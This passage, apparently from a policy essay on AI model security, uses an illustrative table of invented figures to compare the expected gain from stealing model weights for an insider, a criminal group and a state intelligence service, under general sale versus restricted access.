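Suppose a developer withholds a whole model instead of putting it on general sale. As in an earlier example, this raises the value of the stolen weights (V) by half and cuts the chance of stealing them (p) by a fifth, so p × V rises by 20 per cent for every potential thief. The table applies this to an employee who could sell the weights, a criminal group that would use them and a state intelligence service. All the numbers are invented, and the arrows show the change from general sale to restricted access.

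| | Insider | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 25% → 20% | 5% → 4% | 25% → 20% |
| Value, V | $2m → $3m | $4m → $6m | $40m → $60m |
| p × V | $0.50m → $0.60m | $0.20m → $0.24m | $10m → $12m |
| Cost, C | $0.05m | $0.20m | $2m |
| Chance of punishment, q | 40% → 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Punishment, F | $3m | $1m | Not applicable |
| Expected gain | −$0.75m → −$0.95m | −$0.05m → −$0.01m | $8m → $10m |

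Restriction raises the insider's chance of punishment because fewer people work with a withheld model, so investigators have fewer suspects. The $3 million punishment represents about seven years in prison and a lost career. On these assumptions, restriction makes theft less attractive to the insider, even though it makes the weights more valuable.

The result depends on how likely the insider thinks punishment is. If restriction left that estimate unchanged, the insider would steal under general sale when it was below 15 per cent, and under restriction when it was below about 18 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 17 per cent would therefore steal only under restriction. That estimate isn't unrealistically low. If Williams's eight components were eight separate thefts, the authorities caught him once in eight, or about 12 per cent of the time, and counting thieves who were never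 caught would lower the average further. Most employees would never consider stealing, but the developer needs to worry about the few who would.

The criminal group almost breaks even under restriction. It needs a 6.25 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt under general sale, but only about 4.2 per cent under restriction. Level 3 security should keep most such groups' chances below both figures. The free models may matter even more, since many criminals would gain much less than $6 million from having Mythos instead of GLM-5.3.

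The state expects to gain under both policies, and no prison sentence changes that. The theft would still be worth at least $2 million unless security cut the state's chance of success below 5 per cent under general sale, or below 3.3 per cent under restriction. Developers at level 3 don't claim they can stop a determined state.
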